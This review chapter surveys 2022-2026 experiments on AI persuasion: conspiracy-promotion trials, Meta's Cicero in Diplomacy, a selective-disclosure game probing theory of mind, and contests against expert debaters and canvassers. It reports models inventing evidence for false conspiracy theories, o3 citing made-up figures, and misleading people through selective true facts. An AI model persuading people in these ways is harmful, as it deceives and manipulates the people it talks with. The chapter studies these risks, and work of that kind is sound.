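### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

The quiz leaves open whether models can mislead people just as well on subjects those people care about. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) studied this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 US adults. The experiments paid nobody for accuracy. They also had no human persuaders, so they compare a model arguing for a claim with a model arguing against it.

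Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. Only people who answered between 25 and 75 could continue, which left room to move them in either direction. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the chosen theories as false. Participants then chatted with a model instructed to argue for or against the theory. The chat typically took between five and six minutes in the first three experiments. Afterwards, participants rated the theory again.

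| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change in belief when it argued against the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

When allowed to invent evidence, GPT-4o was about as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it. OpenAI's standard safeguards made no noticeable difference, since the ordinary model argued for the theory in 97% of cases when told to, the same rate as the version without safeguards.

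The experiments had no control group, but Costello and colleagues point to similar earlier studies in which people who chatted about something else barely changed their beliefs. Random assignment makes the gap between the two groups reliable, at 25.7 points in the first experiment. The split between the rise in one group and the fall in the other is less certain. If merely discussing a theory raised belief by two points, for example, the true effects would be 11.6 points up and 14.1 points down.

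Arguments for and against a theory also produced different patterns of change, despite similar averages. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Models that promoted a theory led many people to think it might be partly true, while those that argued against one convinced fewer people but led some of them to give it up almost entirely.

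#### What an instruction to be accurate changed

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues stopped allowing GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to always use accurate and truthful arguments. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%. The effect of those arguments on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6, while its arguments against the theories remained about as effective as before.

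The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations meant to promote the theory, the model did not really try, and often ended up arguing against it. Belief dropped by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model did as it was told but used weaker arguments, and achieved 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to the conversations in which the model changed sides, but their figures suggest a more even split, with weaker arguments accounting for about four of the seven points lost and changes of side for about three. These findings are exploratory, because the team did not preregister the third experiment separately and compared it with groups recruited at other times.

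Even when its claims were accurate, the model could still raise belief in conspiracy theories by selecting suspicious-sounding facts and leaving out the context that explained them. Most of the claims GPT-4o made for these theories were true even before the new instruction. A fact-checker checking each statement separately would find little to object to in such a conversation, although its conclusion is false.

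The fourth experiment showed that developers can build similar limits into a model. The researchers again allowed the models to invent evidence, and three of the four did so freely. Of the claims they made in favour of conspiracy theories, 41% were false for Claude Opus 4.6, 82% for Grok 4 and 89% for Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, and belief in the theory fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

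#### What people would pass on

The fourth experiment also had participants write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and rate how likely they would be to share it. Here the truth did have an advantage. After hearing arguments against the theory, the share of people who would post in support of it fell by 24 percentage points. After arguments for it, the share rose by only about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which was not quite significant. It did not clearly change with Gemini. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately suspect. However, nobody published the posts, and people's intentions to share only roughly predict what they actually share.

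Corrections worked well, at least immediately. After the first experiment, the researchers told all the participants who had heard arguments for their own theory that the AI might have used false information. A new instance of GPT-4o then went through the false claims with them. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. But participants rated the theory straight after this second conversation, so it is unclear how long the effect lasted. The people who had arranged the deception also told participants about it within minutes, an advantage that the targets of a real campaign would not have.

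## Strategy games with hidden information, 2022 to 2026

In the quiz and conspiracy experiments, the persuader's only aim was to change the target's answer. In a strategy game, players persuade each other in order to win something else, such as territory, and they often have to work out first what the other player knows and wants. Psychologists call the ability to understand behaviour in terms of beliefs and desires "theory of mind". The main experiment on the question suggests that a model can persuade people without much of it.

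### Winning at Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players control European powers just before the First World War. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their moves at once. Promises are not binding. Players compete for supply centres, map regions that count as points.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta program that combined a language model with a planner. The planner predicted the other players' moves from the board and the conversations so far. It then chose moves for Cicero and for the player Cicero was talking to, and the language model turned these into messages, such as a request for support in taking Bulgaria. Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing an AI. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its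 opponents.

Cicero could have earned that score with good moves, persuasive messages or both. In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) separated the two by recording, before negotiations started, what each player planned to do. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient followed it and had not already planned to. Cicero won 20 of their 24 games, but only 10.9% of its suggestions to people were persuasive, compared with 21.1% of people's suggestions to each other.

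Some of that gap may reflect distrust. Players knew that Cicero was in the game and became good at identifying it. They judged 14.4% of its messages to be lies, twice the rate for messages from people, although Cicero broke its commitments to people about half as often as people did. The software that detected persuasion also missed more than a quarter of cases.

Still, Cicero's messages do not seem to be why it won. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games between copies of Cicero. A copy gained about 0.2 more supply centres with the most useful kind of message than with random messages from old games, and 2.8 more when playing France than when playing Russia. These games had no human players, so they show only that Cicero could play well without much help from language.

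Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that Cicero could not plan when to reveal information or ask a question, and both skills were decisive in a later game.

### A game of selective disclosure

In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), a persuader and a target discuss three policy proposals. Each proposal raises, lowers or does not affect each of three attributes, which makes nine facts. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose one particular proposal. The target knows only five, and likes, dislikes or is indifferent to each attribute.

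Here is an invented game based on one of their topics, a school's lunch menu. The persuader wants proposal A. The target likes student choice and animal welfare, and does not care about the school's budget. The target knows every fact except the four in bold.

| Proposal | School budget | Student choice | Animal welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Improves | No effect | **Improves** |
| B | Worsens | **Improves** | **Improves** |
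| C | No effect | Improves | **Worsens** |

A rational target adds up the facts it knows, counting +1 for an improvement in something it likes, −1 for a worsening, and 0 for anything it is indifferent to or does not know about. At the start, only C has a point, for student choice. The table below shows what happens as the persuader discloses more.

| Facts disclosed | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Target chooses |
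|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A improves animal welfare | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A improves animal welfare, C worsens it | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| All four | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

After the first disclosure, A and C are tied and the target keeps its earlier choice, so praising A is not enough. If the persuader discloses everything, the target chooses B. The persuader therefore has to disclose one fact in favour of A and one against C, and nothing about B.

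The right facts to disclose also depend on the target's values. If the target disliked animal welfare, the same two disclosures would lower A to −1 and raise C to 2. Moore and colleagues therefore ran every experiment in two versions. In one, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued. In the other, the persuader had to ask for this information or infer it from the conversation.

A persuader that disclosed facts at random would rarely win. If it draws six times from the nine facts, with repeats allowed, it has a (7/9)⁶, or about 22%, chance of avoiding both facts about B that the target is missing. If it avoids them, it has about a 34% chance of drawing both useful facts. Its overall chance of winning is therefore about 7.5%, and drawing more or fewer times lowers that chance.

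### A rational bot as the target

The target in the first experiment was a bot whose choices followed the table exactly. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and emotional appeals had no effect on it. GPT-4o sorted each message by whether it disclosed a fact or asked about the bot's knowledge or values, and the bot then gave a scripted reply.

The persuaders were OpenAI's o3, a model from April 2025 that reasons at length before it answers, and 124 people recruited through Prolific. The human results came from an earlier study of the same game, *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). Each type of persuader played about 200 games of each version.

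When the bot's knowledge and values were visible, o3 won 65% of its games and people won 22%. When they were hidden, o3 won 6%, no better than chance, while people won 29%.

In the hidden version, people asked an average of 6.1 questions per game about what the bot knew or wanted, and disclosed 2.5 facts. o3 asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts, so it often disclosed too much. In one published game about AI policy, o3 disclosed four facts in its first message and praised its proposal for raising public trust in AI. It learned that the bot disliked public trust only when it asked later in the game.

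Planning theory of mind means using an understanding of someone's beliefs and desires to plan how to change what they do. Moore and colleagues conclude that people showed this ability, but they found no evidence of it in o3. They suggest that o3 instead relies on learned associations between situations and the arguments that tend to work in them.

However, people were not good at the game overall. Although some won every time, others never won. They also did no better when they could see the bot's knowledge and values, which should have made the game much easier. The 2025 study's researchers suspect that many participants had trouble reading and understanding the instructions.

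### People as targets

In the second experiment, the targets were people instead of a bot, but they played someone with assigned values. They earned a $1 bonus whenever they chose the best proposal under those values, and human persuaders earned $1 for each success. In the third experiment, targets kept their own values, which the researchers estimated from a survey, and persuaders could also try to change what the target cared about. In both experiments, nobody learned until afterwards whether their partner had been o3 or a person.

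| Target | Target's knowledge and values | Human persuaders succeeded | o3 succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person with assigned values | Visible | 35% of 62 games | 66% of 35 games |
| Person with assigned values | Hidden | 34% of 44 games | 51% of 43 games |
| Person with own values | Visible | 54% of 48 games | 94% of 18 games |
| Person with own values | Hidden | 37% of 57 games | 43% of 23 games |

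In the hidden version, o3 almost never persuaded the bot but persuaded about half of the people. It asked them few questions, averaging 0.4 per game when targets had assigned values and 0.6 when they had their own. Its lead over human persuaders was significant only in the visible versions. In the hidden versions, the safest reading is that it did about as well as human persuaders.

Moore and colleagues calculated what the bot would have chosen after each conversation to see how much of this success came from disclosing the right facts. In the hidden version with assigned values, the disclosures would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was a human or o3, so nearly all the persuasion must have come from something the bot ignores.

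One possible explanation is that people and the bot treated ties differently. When two proposals were level, the bot always kept its earlier choice, but a person may see no harm in choosing the one the persuader wants. Another possible explanation is that invented details swayed people. In the published conversations, o3 told one target that extra menu options would waste 15% to 20% of the food, and another that 2% of an ocean-energy project's revenue would restore kelp beds and coral. Neither figure was among the nine facts. The bot would have ignored such claims, but people had no way to check them.

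The number of game facts a persuader disclosed did not predict success, but later contests with expert persuaders suggest that AI's lead comes partly from making more factual claims of any kind.

#### More than half of the games did not count

The second experiment produced 413 games, but the analysis kept only 184. Of the others, 47 were never finished, and the researchers dropped 182 because the target failed an initial check. Before reading any messages, targets had to say which proposal they would choose, and they failed if it was not the best one given their assigned values and the facts they had.

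This rule is reasonable because a target who ignores the assigned values is playing a different game, and the persuader cannot have influenced a choice made before the conversation. But it removed half of the finished games, so the results describe only targets who followed the instructions or happened to pick the right proposal.

In the third experiment, the analysis kept 146 of 422 games. The check removed 75% of the finished games with o3 and 49% of those with human persuaders. Targets were assigned to persuaders at random, so these rates should have been similar. The difference suggests that the two groups of targets were not well matched, which can easily happen when only 79 people each play several games. The 94% figure comes from 17 of 18 games.

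When Moore and colleagues repeated the analysis with every finished game included, o3 was still significantly ahead in the visible versions of both experiments. In the third experiment, it was now significantly ahead in the hidden version too. The exclusions therefore probably did not create o3's lead. But the larger sample includes targets who may have favoured the persuader's proposal from the start, so it is not a clean measure of persuasion either.

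The comparison with chance is also a problem because the 7.5% baseline assumes a target who reasons like the bot. A target choosing at random among three proposals would pick the persuader's a third of the time, which is about how often human persuaders succeeded with targets who had assigned values. The experiments had no control group to show how many targets would have switched without persuasion.

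Moore and colleagues argue that careless choices were not the explanation, because targets almost never ended up with a worse proposal than the bot would have chosen. This is weak evidence, because in the school lunch game the target's original choice, C, is the worst option once all the facts are known, so even a random switch would be an improvement. None of this affects the comparison between o3 and human persuaders, because both faced the same kind of target.

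### Whether o3 persuaded without planning around another mind

The argument for that conclusion is that winning the hidden version against the bot requires planning around the bot's information and goals, which o3 could not do. Since o3 did persuade people, by this argument it must have done so by other means.

The bot experiment shows fairly clearly that o3, given the ordinary instructions, does not find out enough about its target before trying to persuade it. When o3 could see what the target knew and wanted, it was much better than people at working out which facts to disclose, so the experiment does not show that o3 is unable to reason about such information.

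In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues also tried variations of the hidden version with an earlier model, o1-preview, which normally won about 20% of these games. After it read a transcript of one well-played game, it won 60%. When the program made it choose on every turn between asking a question and disclosing a fact, it won 80%. Merely suggesting that it ask about the target's preferences did not help. Each variation had only 20 games, but an increase from 20% to 80% is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

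These results are consistent with a model that has much of the necessary ability but doesn't use it unprompted. Moore and colleagues regard knowing what to ask as an essential part of theory of mind, since it requires a sense of what the other player might know or want. That is reasonable, but the failure could also come from a habit of making a pitch before asking questions. o1-preview disclosed an average of 2.3 facts in its first message, compared with 0.5 for people. Chatbots mostly learn from conversations in which people say what they want, and users generally expect an answer rather than a list of questions.

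Habit may explain some of the human results too. People asked the bot 3.4 questions per game even when the answers were already on their screens. If they asked out of habit, their questions in the hidden version are weaker evidence of a plan.

The bot's values also put a generic pitch at a disadvantage. A computer assigned them, so the bot could dislike student achievement or public trust. Most people like both, and a persuader who assumes so without asking will usually be right, even though this is a crude way to model another mind. This may partly explain why o3 did better with people who kept their own values than with the bot.

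Moore and colleagues mention other explanations for o3's failure, including limits on planning over several steps and keeping track of information. They also note that the bot breaks the normal rules of conversation by never offering anything useful unless asked. A person might say, without prompting, that the health of the oceans matters most to them. One target did say this, and o3 replied that its proposal was therefore the clear choice. o3 tailored that reply to what the target wanted, but the calculation of what the bot would have chosen includes only disclosed facts, so the reply doesn't count towards it.

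In the third experiment, o3 succeeded in 94% of games when it could see the target's survey answers and 43% when it could not. If that difference is real, knowing the target's views helped o3 a great deal, which would also count against the idea that it made little use of them. But the difference was no longer significant when the researchers included every finished game, so it is weak evidence either way.

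The experiments support the more modest conclusion that persuading people in short chats seldom requires careful planning around what those people know. This applies to human persuaders as well. They could plan this way against the bot, at least some of the time, but they asked people far fewer questions than they asked the bot, and what they disclosed to people would hardly ever have persuaded the bot.

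Other research does not settle how much understanding the target helps a model persuade. de Wynter and Yuan (2025), in *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, also argue that models can persuade without understanding. In their study, 11% of participants said they had changed their minds after debating GPT-4 Turbo, which had instructions based on a formal set of debating rules. Language models then did poorly at judging the arguments in the transcripts, but they were not the models that had debated, so the study does not show that one model could persuade without understanding. If each of the 28 debates had a different participant, the 11% is only about three people.

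In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2025) found that a model can persuade better when it considers what its target thinks. They trained a small model to consider likely objections to its claim, and added a component that predicted how far the target agreed with each objection. The model was more persuasive than the much larger GPT-4o, with a relative gain of 39.4%. The targets were other language models, and people might respond differently.

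### Whether the result extends to newer models

o3 is no longer among the strongest models, and its failure in the hidden version may not carry over to its successors. The move from o1-preview to o3 brought no improvement there, so progress is not automatic. But o1-preview improved so much when the program forced it to choose between asking and telling that a newer model might overcome the problem simply by asking first.

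*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) tested some newer models on a related skill: giving characters in a simulated building particular beliefs by moving people and objects between rooms, without conversation. To make someone wrongly believe that a clock is in a cupboard, for example, a model could let them see the clock there, send them out of the room and then move it. Some tasks involved beliefs about what another character believed, and many required the model to create several beliefs at once.

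GPT-5 completed about 80% of the tasks that involved a false belief, and was the only one of six models to outperform the 40 human participants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed about 48%. The human participants were more consistent than GPT-5 across settings, such as a hospital and a hotel. Slater and colleagues caution that models may have used shortcuts.

The results weaken the claim that language models in general cannot plan around other minds. But the characters always went where the model sent them and had no hidden wishes for it to discover, so the task does not test whether GPT-5 would ask a stranger what they want before trying to persuade them. It is closer to the visible version of the disclosure game, where o3 already outperformed people.

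## Contests against paid expert persuaders, 2025 and 2026

In most of the games described so far, the human persuaders were students or online workers with little training and at most a small bonus at stake. A model that out-persuades them might still lose to a professional persuader. Hackenburg and Ibrahim (2026) compared GPT-4 with professional political consultants, but only through written messages. Belluzzo and colleagues had experienced debaters face Llama, but the debaters were trying to persuade judges.

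Hackenburg and colleagues compared how well language models and paid experts persuade people in live conversation. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 295 human persuaders, 6,923 targets and 18,978 conversations. Three of the experiments measured changes in opinion on UK policy, and the last measured donations to charity. The paper came out in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. A revised version later that year added a follow-up survey and changed the title to limit the claim to text-based dialogue.

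### Ten policies and a chat window

The targets were adults recruited through Prolific and paid about £12 an hour. In the policy experiments, each target first rated their agreement with one of ten statements. Each statement named a policy and its main drawback.

| The UK should... | Even if... |
|---|---|
| Return historic objects such as the Parthenon Marbles | Museums lose exhibits and tourist income |
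| Abolish the two-child limit on benefits | Welfare spending rises |
| Allow more immigrants | Public services come under strain |
| Keep the monarchy | It costs taxpayers money and the head of state remains unelected |
| Legalise physician-assisted suicide | Some ill or disabled people feel pressure to choose it |
| Ban social media for under-16s | They don't want a ban |
| Back a peace deal in which Ukraine gives up territory | Russia keeps the land |
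| Punish peaceful protesters who block roads, railways or energy sites more harshly | More of them face arrest and longer sentences |
| Protect controversial speech at universities | Many people find it racist or harmful |
| Raise the state pension age | People in demanding jobs work into their late sixties |

The software then randomly assigned the target to a human persuader, an AI persuader or the control group, whose members chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral topic. Human persuaders and their targets had to be online at the same time, so the researchers opened the platform for four hours at a time.

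The persuader and target took strict turns typing. Human persuaders could not start typing until the target had replied, and nobody could paste in text. Conversations lasted two to ten turns, with a median length of 14 minutes. The target could leave after the second turn, and the software ended the chat if either side was inactive for four minutes. After the conversation, the target rated the statement again. Targets could return for conversations about other policies.

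Hackenburg and colleagues compared each type of persuader with the control group using a model that predicts a target's final rating from their starting rating, the policy, the number of conversations they had already had, and the type of partner. The model also allows for some persuaders being better than others and some targets being easier to move.

The AI persuaders across the three policy experiments were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were instructed to persuade mainly by providing information, because this had been the most effective strategy in an earlier experiment.

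### Finding and paying good human persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues started with 132 ordinary Prolific workers, chosen to represent the UK population. The best tenth earned an extra £10, much as in the quiz that Claude won. Including this group lets readers compare the newer models with the kind of people used in earlier experiments.

The researchers had already held a tournament on the same platform to find more persuasive amateurs. Forecasting tournaments have shown that some amateurs consistently predict events better than their peers, and the researchers wanted to know whether some are also consistently more persuasive. Over three weeks and four rounds, 1,154 Prolific workers held 9,475 conversations with a separate pool of 2,634 targets. The most persuasive players in each round advanced. The researchers invited roughly the top 10% to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

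Luck must have helped some of the tournament winners, since the average entrant had only about eight conversations. But the main experiment measured the winners again with new targets, so earlier luck could not raise their scores.

The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international debating competition. Four were world champions and 11 continental champions. They chose the ten policies by vote, picking those they expected to argue most persuasively, and every other group had to argue for the same ones. Forty-three of the debaters returned for the second experiment after coaching. For the third, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

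| | Laypeople | Tournament winners | Elite debaters | Coached debaters | Canvassers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuaders | 132 | 87 | 56 | 43 | 19 |
| Hourly pay | £12 | £24 | £30 | £30 | £140 |
| Prizes | £10 for the top 10% | £1,000, £750, £500 and £250 for the top four | Same | Same | Same |
| Average bonus per conversation | None | About £8 | About £8.50 | About £10 | None |
| Time to prepare | None | 4 days | 21 days | About 6 weeks | 7 days |
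| Paid research | None | None | About 8 hours | About 16 hours | None |
| Practice conversations | None | 13 | About 5 | About 25 | None |
| Chose the policies | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Coaching | No | No | No | About 8 hours | No |

The figures for coached debaters include what they had already received as elite debaters, and their practice conversations include those of the first experiment.

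The bonus per conversation was £15 multiplied by the persuader's effectiveness relative to the AI, so someone who moved targets half as far as the AI did would earn £7.50. Elite debaters earned an average of £159 each in bonuses, and £267 after coaching, on top of their hourly pay. These bonuses were far larger than the quiz's.

This rule is better than most in earlier games because it rewards measured changes in opinion, so debaters gained nothing by sounding clever or joining a majority. The weakness was that persuaders got no feedback until the coaching began. Debaters had practice conversations to get used to the chat window and to talking with Prolific participants, but they never learned how persuasive they had been. Tournament players learned only whether they had advanced.

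### The AI's lead over each group

| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead, in points | 95% interval for the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |
| Coached debaters | 9.7 | 4.1 | 2.5 to 5.7 |
| Canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |

The AI moved targets by about 13 or 14 points in every experiment, calculated by adding each human group's effect to the AI's lead over that group. Laypeople moved them a little over a third as far, and coached debaters about 70% as far.

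Humans did better with selection, training and preparation, but the groups differed in too many ways to separate these effects. Tournament winners did 2.5 points better than ordinary laypeople, which could reflect talent, practice, higher pay or the four days they had to read up on the policies. Higher pay alone was not enough to produce the best results, since the canvassers earned by far the highest hourly rate but did slightly worse than the tournament winners. This may be because most of the canvassers' experience was in speaking to people rather than typing.

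The AI's lead was significant on all ten policies, where it ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points, and in 46 of the 49 subgroups of targets the researchers examined. It was larger among people who initially disagreed with the policy. The lead was 8.7 points for a target at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points for one at the 75th. Part of this difference is probably because targets who already agree have little room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the policy.

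A few exceptional humans could go unnoticed in an average, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect for each persuader, with separate estimates before and after coaching. The highest of the 318 estimates from the first two experiments was 9.9 points, for a coached debater, compared with the AI's average of 13.9.

People who can match the AI in this setting must be rare, but the data can't exclude one or two. Depending on the group, persuaders averaged between 8 and 25 conversations each, so luck plays a large part in any individual's results. The statistical model compensates by pulling each estimate towards the group's average, which would also lower the estimate for an exceptional persuader. Without this adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI. The researchers point out that chance would produce about 16 such results, but that assumes every human is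 exactly as persuasive as the AI. If nearly all of them are worse, chance should produce far fewer.

#### Coaching with the AI that had beaten them

The coaching tool let the debaters chat with the AI and read its instructions. It also showed them their old transcripts, marked with how much each target's opinion had changed, and let them see what the AI would have written in their place at any point. They used it for two four-hour sessions.

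The debaters applied some of the coaching. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made 54% more checkable factual claims, about 1.6 more per conversation. But their effect on targets rose by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may not have made them more persuasive.

In the June version, Hackenburg and colleagues write that coaching narrowed the AI's lead from 6.0 points to 4.1. The 6.0 comes from a model fitted to the first two experiments together, whereas the first experiment alone gave a lead of 4.6. Compared with 4.6, coaching narrowed the lead by half a point. Eight hours is also little time to change a style of argument that the debaters had practised for nine years on average. Board-game players have improved by studying AI that beat them, but presumably over a longer time.

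### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, elite debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds to respond. The AI averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues suspected that the AI's lead came from producing more text in a given time. They tested this in the second experiment by pairing some targets with an AI whose replies had to match a debater's in length and speed.

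The waiting was easy to arrange. For each message, the software drew a delay at random from a bell-shaped distribution with the extremes cut off, aiming for an average of 92 seconds. Length was harder, because the models followed word limits only loosely. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore gave each model a new word target every day, calculated so that its average over the whole experiment would match the debaters':

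target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average message length, p is the share of planned conversations completed, and M is the model's average length so far. The completed conversations contribute p × M to the final average, and the remaining ones will contribute (1 − p) × target. Setting their sum equal to E and solving for the target gives the formula.

Suppose the debaters averaged 51 words per message, and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring its final average down to 51 if it kept to that for the remaining 60%. The method matches only the average, so individual messages could still be much longer or shorter than a debater's.

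With these limits, the AI's lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained AI, and this comparison is reliable because assignment was random. The AI therefore needed its greater throughput to beat the best-prepared humans, who had spent about 16 paid hours researching the policies and another eight being coached.

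The researchers always limited the AI's reply speed and message length together, so it is unclear which limit mattered. Slow replies may have bored targets, and short ones may have left out the best arguments.

The constraint may also have changed who targets thought they were talking to. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell targets whether their partner was a person or an AI, or ask them to guess, but targets rated the constrained AI 7.5 points higher for human-likeness. An instant 300-word reply is a strong hint that no person typed it. Jillian Fisher of the University of Washington, quoted in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, suspects that people see other humans as more fallible than machines. If so, part of the AI's lead could come from targets recognising it as a machine, and the constraint would have removed some of that advantage too.

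### Whether more claims mean more persuasion

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI was more persuasive because its greater throughput let it make more factual claims. Their software extracted every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and searched the web to verify it. The unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and the constrained AI about 12.

Restricting the AI to shorter, slower messages lowered targets' ratings of the strength of its arguments and of how much they had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by about half as much. The constraint therefore seems to have made the AI less informative to a greater extent than it made it less warm.

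Each doubling of a group's average number of claims also went with a roughly equal increase in persuasion, and this relationship accounted for 89% of the variation between groups. When the researchers compared individual conversations, adjusting for the number of claims and leaving out the constrained AI, the difference between human and AI persuaders shrank to a non-significant 0.9 points, as one would expect if claims explained most of the lead.

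#### Why the correlation does not settle it

The 89% is weaker evidence than it sounds because it comes from a small number of group averages. The first two experiments had only four groups of human persuaders, and with four points, a fit that close would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Elite debaters cited more facts than laypeople, but they also had more training, preparation and pay, and any of these differences could have made them more persuasive.

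A persuader may also make more claims because the target is interested, asks questions and stays for more turns. That target may have been open to changing their mind from the start.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the coached debaters made only about 4.6 claims per conversation. The constrained AI made 12, more than twice as many, but the two were equally persuasive. The AI gained 4.2 points when it went from 12 claims to 37, roughly a threefold increase. If similar proportional increases have similar effects at lower counts, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by between three and four points, but the interval rules out a lead of more than 1.6.

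The researchers' own analysis also suggests this. When they included the constrained AI and adjusted for the number of claims, humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI, although the difference was not quite significant. Perhaps a claim is more persuasive when it comes from a skilled debater, who may choose it to suit the target. Or perhaps the number of words matters more than the number of claims, since the constrained AI and the debaters wrote messages of about the same length and were equally persuasive. Coaching also led the debaters to make 50% more claims without a clear gain in persuasion.

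A 2025 experiment gives better evidence about whether giving more information makes a model more persuasive. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) describes how researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere had more than 42,000 people in the UK discuss politics with 19 language models. Models told to pack in information were more persuasive, while personalising the arguments made little difference. The researchers chose each model's instructions, so the result can't be explained by models giving more information to people who were more interested. But an instruction to give more facts may also change the length or tone of a message. A cleaner test would have the same model write messages of equal length at equal speed, some full of facts and others built around a story or a moral appeal.

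Hackenburg and colleagues have published 24 example conversations and the measurements from the rest. Outside researchers can use these to reanalyse the claim counts, but they cannot recount most of the claims without the other transcripts. The AI Security Institute, a UK government body that supported the study, does not allow transcripts to be shared with third parties. It is concerned about personal data and about people using transcripts labelled with their results to train more persuasive models.

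#### Accurate claims and inaccurate ones

The link with persuasion was weaker when Hackenburg and colleagues counted only accurate claims. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Science News reports that in the 2025 experiment, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from about 80% to 60% when it was instructed to deliver facts instead of using other tactics.

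Targets' sense of having learned something is a weak safeguard against false claims. Costello and colleagues report that participants in the conspiracy experiments rated models that argued for a conspiracy theory as more informative than models that argued against one. The lower learning ratings for the constrained AI therefore show that targets felt less informed, but they may have learned just as many true things.

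A stream of plausible statements may persuade people almost as well as a stream of true ones. To check 37 claims in 14 minutes, targets would have had to check one every 23 seconds. Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026), is more optimistic about the results. He considers it good news for human reasonableness that facts persuade people, and argues that if persuasion requires evidence, reality limits what anyone can be persuaded of. He is right that the AI did not need any sinister trick, but his argument is reassuring only if targets can tell true claims from false ones during the conversation.

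Hackenburg and colleagues add that human political messages are often selective or misleading too. Whether AI leaves people better or worse informed depends on whether it is more accurate than what they would otherwise have read or heard.

#### Sounding certain

The quiz experiment had suggested that emphatic words such as "absolutely" explained part of Claude's lead over human persuaders. Here, the AI used fewer of these words than the human persuaders and still beat them, so using more of them cannot be the reason it won.

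It may still have mattered in the quiz, where the models were older and targets often had only their partner's manner to judge by. A persuader can also convey certainty without emphatic words. "The policy would affect 400,000 children" sounds more certain than "this would absolutely affect a lot of children", but a count of emphatic words would miss it. The evidence rules out the simple version of the explanation but leaves open whether targets took the AI's precise details as a sign that it knew the subject.

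### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment, the persuaders asked for donations, because earlier research had found that the conversations that change opinions most are not always the ones that lead to action. Eighteen canvassers from the fundraising firm AppcoUK competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had been the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments.

The researchers chose Save the Children because the firm's team had raised money for it from 2016 to 2023, collecting £824,297 from 22,583 donors. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Claude's instructions were to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation that typically took ten minutes, each target decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate.

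In the June version, targets who talked with Claude gave 17.2 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked with a canvasser gave 6.4 pence more. The difference between Claude and the canvassers was 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. More people gave something after talking with Claude, and those who gave also gave larger amounts.

Hackenburg and colleagues describe Claude as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers. This ratio is much less certain than the difference between the two effects, because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence. Claude would be many times as effective if the canvassers' true effect were near the bottom of that range, but perhaps one and a half times as effective if it were near the top.

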